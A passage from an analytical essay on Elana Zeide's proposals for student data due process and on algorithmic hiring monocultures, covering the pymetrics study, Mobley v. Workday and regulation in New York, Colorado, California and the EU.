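- promoting educational equity
- guaranteeing technological due process
- promoting democratic values, including a say for students in privacy policy
- practicing responsible data stewardship

The due process principle is meant to make the three before it enforceable. Schools would have to be open about how they collect and use data, provide clear procedures for contesting "inaccurate information or unfair inferences," and have a way to hold algorithmic systems accountable. Beyond formal complaint procedures, Zeide wants protections that make the systems serve education rather than administrative convenience. Procedures would become more sophisticated as children get older.

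Zeide's principle goes well beyond FERPA's right of correction because it covers "unfair inferences." The right of correction suits a record that wrongly lists a student as absent, but not an early warning system that gives her a 70% chance of failing. That figure may be an accurate summary of what happened to past students with similar data, so there is no error to correct, yet it may not reflect that she missed a month because of an operation. Under Zeide's principle, she could argue that the school shouldn't conclude from it that she is likely to fail.

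Zeide would give students and families a meaningful chance to challenge determinations that affect educational opportunities, which presumably include course placement, discipline and accusations of cheating. No school could hold a hearing each time an adaptive program chooses an exercise, so her other safeguards have to cover these smaller decisions. She calls for "rigorous pre-implementation testing for bias" and for continued monitoring of whether a system affects some groups worse than others. Monitoring is needed as well as testing because a program that passed its tests may behave differently with new students or after an update.

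Zeide leaves open who would do the testing. An ordinary school often couldn't, because it may have only a handful of students with a given disability, far too few to measure an error rate. Vendors or states could pool results from many schools, and a school can at least refuse to buy a product without such results. Linkletter reports that Brock University in Ontario has adopted an ethics framework that treats buying a proctoring tool that disproportionately flags darker-skinned students as an avoidable risk.

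### Who hears the challenge

The 2022 stopgap is in some tension with what Zeide wrote in 2025. There she cites the law professor Fanna Gamal for the point that FERPA hearings offer little recourse, because the administrators who decide them are often the officials who created the record or their colleagues. Gamal (2023), in *The Private Life of Education*, describes the hearing as "largely controlled and conducted by the school." Federal rules bar anyone with a direct interest in the outcome from presiding, but allow another official from the same school to do so.

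Gamal's main example is Gavin Grimm, a transgender student in Virginia whose school board refused to correct the sex on his records despite a court order stating that he was male and the state's confirmation that his new birth certificate was valid. A federal appeals court recognized that a FERPA hearing before the same board would not help him. Grimm won under the Equal Protection Clause and Title IX, which prohibits sex discrimination in education, although the board had not technically violated FERPA.

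Zeide's two positions are compatible if the stopgap is useful mainly for review and explanation. A student who obtains the recording can show it to a dean, a disability office or a lawyer, even if the formal hearing is hopeless. The stopgap works much better for the college students in *Big Proctor* than for the younger students in the 2025 article, because parents hold younger students' FERPA rights. If monitoring software flags a fifteen-year-old's searches about reproductive health, the parent entitled to challenge the record may be the person she most wants to keep it from. Younger students would need a right of their own and a reviewer from outside the school.

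Zeide responds to the objection that children aren't mature enough to make important privacy decisions by placing protection and autonomy on a continuum. Parents would consent for elementary students, middle school students would have limited autonomy, and high school students would have broader control over their own information. This is a good answer to the assumption that students must have either full control or none. It helps less when a particular parent and teenager disagree, and age is only a rough guide to maturity. The objection is weaker against due process than against consent, since a ten-year-old can explain that they were sick during a particular week without understanding a privacy policy.

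Others may object that schools need discretion to operate efficiently. Zeide replies that this too assumes that either parents or institutions must be in charge, and that respecting students' intellectual privacy can improve learning. Her reply doesn't really address the extra work for schools. Many of them, as she acknowledges elsewhere in the article, lack the staff and systems for good data governance, and hearings with independent reviewers would give them more to do. It would make sense to offer hearings first for accusations and placements, where a mistake does the most damage.

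The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places more of this work on vendors. It classifies systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, evaluate learning, assign students to a level of education or detect cheating in tests. Vendors must test these systems, examine their data for bias, design them so that people can oversee them, and monitor them after sale. These duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on most software that infers students' emotions has applied since February 2025.

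The Act's testing and monitoring duties resemble those Zeide proposes, although education vendors generally assess their own compliance. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. They can complain to a regulator, but the Act doesn't create a hearing where an independent person could withdraw a cheating flag or change a placement.

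## Hiring algorithms, the "silicon ceiling" and the limits of anti-discrimination law

Many people whom hiring software passes over never learn that the job existed, whereas a student whom software flags for cheating at least has an accusation to answer. Zeide calls this barrier to employment the "silicon ceiling", by analogy with the glass ceiling that keeps women out of senior posts. It arises when a few dominant companies, which she calls opportunity brokers, judge people by the same data and similar criteria. Colleges use these companies' tools too, so the argument applies to admissions as well as hiring.

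### How the ceiling forms

In the Tech Refactored interview, Zeide said that hiring software vendors who promise to find the "most talented" people really find those most similar to people an algorithm has already identified as talented. If an employer has mostly hired men from three universities, the software will rate more men from those universities as promising.

The same preference affects who applies. OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination* describes a job ad that Dolese Bros., a construction company in Oklahoma, placed on Facebook. Of the 20,000 people who saw it, 87% were men. The model predicted who was likely to apply from the traits of current construction workers, over 95% of whom are men. Women made up a larger share of the audience than of the workforce, but nobody knows how many more women would have applied if they had seen the ad. A manager looking at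 the applications might conclude that few women wanted the job.

Matching sites can have a similar effect by showing one person lower-paying openings than another with similar qualifications. Because the same few companies profile people from the same digital footprints, someone who ranks low with one employer is likely to rank low with the next. Zeide also thinks the scale of these platforms pushes employers and job seekers toward the options most likely to succeed, which leaves little room for unusual candidates. The software then uses the people hired as examples of success when it assesses later candidates.

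Zeide writes in her abstract that this system "precludes, rather than denies" opportunity. A rejected applicant can name the employer and the date, and may find out who got the job. A woman who never saw the Dolese advertisement doesn't know she has anything to complain about. She didn't apply, so the company made no decision about her, and the explanation and hearing that Zeide wants for students wouldn't help her.

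In the interview Zeide went further, saying that because job seekers choose among the listings they see, "there's no legal protections on that point." That is probably too strong. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in *Manipulating Opportunity* (2020) that the technology companies between employers and job seekers may be liable under Title VII for discriminatory effects they cause. She also argued that these companies should not be protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. But she thought plaintiffs would struggle to identify and prove such effects afterwards, so she preferred that regulators oversee the systems' fairness. On her account, the woman in Oklahoma might have a legal claim but no practical way to discover it.

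### Ten employers and one screen

The repetition across employers is hard to detect even among people who do apply. To illustrate (the example is not Zeide's), suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers, each of which rejects 70% of them. About 28 people get ten rejections if the employers screen independently (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028), compared with 700 if all ten use the same screen.

Each employer rejects 70% of applicants in both cases, so an auditor who examines only one employer cannot tell the cases apart. The 700 people whom nobody will interview might also have the same mix of races and sexes as the 1,000 who applied, in which case there would be no disparate impact.

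The illustration exaggerates the contrast, because real employers are never fully independent. Ten hospitals would all turn away a surgeon without a license. It also doesn't show how many people end up without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many candidates go without one. If the ten employers have 50 vacancies in total, they hire 50 people either way. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one employer may still be hired by the next, because the first employer's hires leave the pool and the remaining candidates move up.

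This is a good answer to the view that shared software must raise unemployment, but Zeide's claim is more about who gets the jobs and whether the same people lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would take account of new credentials and recent performance, so its rankings would change. But some features change to the applicant's disadvantage. If an algorithm screens applicants by time out of the workforce, for example, every month of rejections makes the next rejection more likely.

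### What happened at 156 employers

*Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and others, proposed that systems that share components would increasingly fail the same people. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues tested the idea on real applications made through pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. About 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications to 156 employers through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022.

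To build a model for a job, pymetrics compared the gameplay of at least 50 people already in that role with random profiles from its database. This closely matches what Zeide describes, since applicants were rated as promising if they played like current staff. The company also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers for most of a year. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model.

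Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations from the software. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, that share would have been about 0.02%, by a rough calculation. The researchers' own comparison, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than would be expected by chance.

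They also found racial disparities, but only when they examined positions separately. Federal guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.9, which passes. But 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An employer could therefore be using a model that fails the test even though the vendor's overall figures pass.

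The evidence on repeated rejection is weaker than the evidence on race. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, and competent employers would reject a weak applicant repeatedly even if they decided independently. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections there were no more common than chance predicted. But the researchers had made the résumés about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would make employers agree. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the excess in repeated rejections at pymetrics came from employers sharing a vendor.

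The ceiling at pymetrics was also incomplete. When the researchers had the company run a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, though a recommendation only got them as far as a human recruiter. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected with their actual choices, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent. For some people, the practical harm may therefore be a much longer job search.

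### Why rivals don't hire the people left out

Gus Hurwitz, who hosted the Tech Refactored interview, was surprised by Zeide's argument. He reasoned that if the software overlooks good workers, a rival employer could hire them, perhaps for lower wages at first, and their pay would rise as other employers noticed them. He suggested a job site that filtered out the obviously good and obviously bad candidates and concentrated on the rest.

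Zeide agreed that employers have an incentive to hire overlooked candidates, but said they can't easily find them because these candidates never rise to the top of the list. The first person on the list and the thousandth may differ very little in predicted success, but a recruiter won't get to number 1,000. The recruiter also won't find out what was lost, since nobody can observe how a person they didn't hire would have performed. Companies often judge these tools by how quickly they fill a vacancy, which wouldn't reveal the mistake either. She also suspected that many employers don't want to take a chance on a candidate who looks slightly more marginal.

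This explains why an employer might not notice the overlooked talent, but a rival with different software would not have the same blind spot. A stronger reply comes from an earlier model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, which Hedden and Raghavan summarize. Two firms each choose between a private algorithm and a more accurate shared one. Under certain assumptions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does. Yet the two would hire better people on average if both used their private algorithms, because two separate assessments contain more information than one assessment used twice. Each firm acts sensibly in that case, so competition alone won't produce the variety that would benefit them both.

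Zeide suggests that employers deliberately create variety by diversifying their data, using different providers and running several kinds of search instead of putting everyone through the same first tier. She hopes that with enough variety across the system, different people will get past the barrier. She also wants scrutiny to cover the advertisements and recommendations that job seekers see, as well as the rankings that recruiters see. When Hurwitz asked for her solution, she admitted that "as most academics, I think I focus more on the problem than the solution."

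The remedy is plausible but lacks detail. Changing vendors may achieve little if both trained their models on similar data. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), by Shomik Jain and others, notes that few organizations can afford to build their own systems, which is one reason they end up with the same ones. Variety also has a drawback, since it favors people who can send out more applications, and Hedden and Raghavan observe that these people tend to be wealthier. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into a single "ensemble", which could be at least as accurate as using them separately, but they are unsure that this is feasible. Everyone's prospects would also still depend on one score, which Zeide presumably wants to avoid.

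An employer could start smaller, for example by sending a random sample of low-ranked applicants to a human recruiter. That would produce some of the evidence Zeide says employers lack about the people they never consider.

### Does the law need changing?

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) describe a "near-consensus" among scholars that civil rights law cannot keep up with algorithms and that new law is needed. They cite earlier work by Pauline Kim as part of this consensus, which they think "has it backwards."

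They argue that disparate-impact claims are easier to prove against software than against people. A manager may judge two identical résumés differently at different times of day, whereas a program applies the same criteria to both. Plaintiffs must usually identify a particular practice that caused the disparity, and in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court refused to treat the separate decisions of thousands of managers as a single practice. An algorithm is a single process that an expert can rerun with altered inputs, which also makes it possible to test whether a less discriminatory version would serve the employer equally well. The claim depends on the model's results, so plaintiffs don't need to explain its reasoning, which is hidden just as a manager's is.

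If this is right, there should be more successful lawsuits than there are. Kim and Eisler argue that there are few because applicants often don't know an algorithm scored them, and those who do know can't see anyone else's results. They would therefore keep the substance of the law and make discrimination easier to detect. They propose letting testers sue after submitting fictitious profiles, requiring employers to report outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators the right to audit aggregate results.

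The testers could do the most about preclusion. A researcher could create two profiles that differ only in sex and compare the vacancies each sees, without having to find a woman who missed an advertisement. Enforcement can also reach advertising. Kim and Eisler mention a 2022 settlement in which Meta, Facebook's owner, paid a $115,054 penalty over discriminatory housing ads. But their essay expressly excludes harms caused by sameness rather than by disparity between groups. If the 700 people in the ten-employer illustration are a representative mix, none of the three reforms would give them a claim.

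The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa puts more of the burden on employers. She has proposed mandatory audits, and in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* she argues that an employer's failure to audit and correct its hiring system could serve as prima facie evidence of intentional discrimination, which suffices unless the employer rebuts it. Employers would then no longer benefit from not checking for discrimination. She also thinks the makers of hiring systems, as brokers, owe a fiduciary duty of care, an idea close to the data stewardship Zeide wants from schools. Kim and Eisler object that audit proposals assume someone has already detected the discrimination. This seems unfair, since an audit is one way to detect it. But an audit of a single employer's applicants would still miss people who never applied and those who kept meeting the same screen at other employers.

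### Mobley v. Workday

The main court test of these arguments is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. Derek Mobley applied for over 100 jobs through the company's platform and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Because Mobley sued the vendor and not the employers, the case could address effects across many employers at once. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court rejected his theory that Workday was an "employment agency", since he hadn't shown that it recruited candidates. It also reports that the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" to which employers had delegated advancing and rejecting applicants. Some opportunity brokers do recruit, so they might fit the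 "employment agency" theory better. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, because Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive notes, though neither covers California. The judge let the claim proceed in a March 6, 2026 order, which the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up as "not much, carry on" (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June the judge also let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif.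 Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On November 10, 2026, the company asked Judge Rita Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says two companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It says recruiters make the decisions, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

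These are one side's arguments, and the last is weaker than it sounds, because similar kinds of outcome could still occur at different rates. But they complicate Kim and Eisler's picture of an algorithm as a single, identifiable practice, because an applicant may face several models with settings that vary by employer. The filings also illustrate the shortage of information that Kim and Eisler describe. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the company handed over doesn't include it.

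One of the challenged features, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters to consider for new vacancies. This is a form of matching, and people it fails to retrieve wouldn't know, so the case comes closer to preclusion than an ordinary dispute over a rejection does, though it doesn't concern advertising. To win, the plaintiffs would still have to show a disparity between protected groups, not just that the same people kept losing out. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the plaintiffs may have to proceed individually, and the pattern across employers could become hidden again.

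### City, state and federal rules

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to notify candidates when they use certain automated hiring tools, have the tools independently audited for bias each year and publish a summary of the results. But the city's rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, which excludes advertising, recommendations and most searches for people to invite to apply. The audits compare selection rates by race and sex, and vendors may supply data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues say the city's example calculation appears to pool all of this data. Under that method, pymetrics' overall figures would look acceptable, and the average would hide the positions with large disparities. Pooling also doesn't reveal whether the same people are rejected repeatedly, because the audit counts selections without tracking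 individuals.

Employers have some discretion over whether the law applies to their software, and many have published no audit. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but also a December 2025 state audit that criticized the city's enforcement.

Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, was broader. It required both developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs and "employment opportunity", a phrase that arguably includes advertising and matching. It also entitled people to notice and, after an adverse decision, an explanation and a chance to appeal. These rights help rejected applicants much more than people who never saw the vacancy. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while they considered changes.

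California comes closest to addressing Zeide's concern about advertising. The state's civil rights rules on automated employment decisions, in effect since October 2025, include directing job advertisements to targeted groups as an example of what they cover. They also apply to agents that recruit or screen for an employer, and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They don't provide a way to measure what happens to one person across many employers. California's separate privacy regulations require risk assessments for some systems, but Kim and Eisler note that businesses only have to send the regulator summaries, not routine results by protected group.

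Other states have focused on discrimination by individual employers. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and since October 2026 Connecticut has barred them from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, according to Mills.

The federal government, by contrast, has turned against disparate-impact liability. After a 2025 executive order opposing it, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued a memo on June 9, 2026, questioning whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Kim and Eisler read the memo as a sign that the administration would no longer pursue such claims. A later administration could reverse that position, and private plaintiffs can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. But the federal withdrawal matters especially for preclusion, because a federal agency, unlike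 most private plaintiffs, can investigate an advertising system without waiting for a job seeker to discover what she wasn't shown.

Federal agencies also lack the data to find repeated rejections. Large employers' annual reports give only aggregate workforce figures, so agencies cannot use them to follow an applicant from one company to the next. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can contain one person's results at many employers. Their study depended on pymetrics' cooperation, and they worry that publishing it may discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily.
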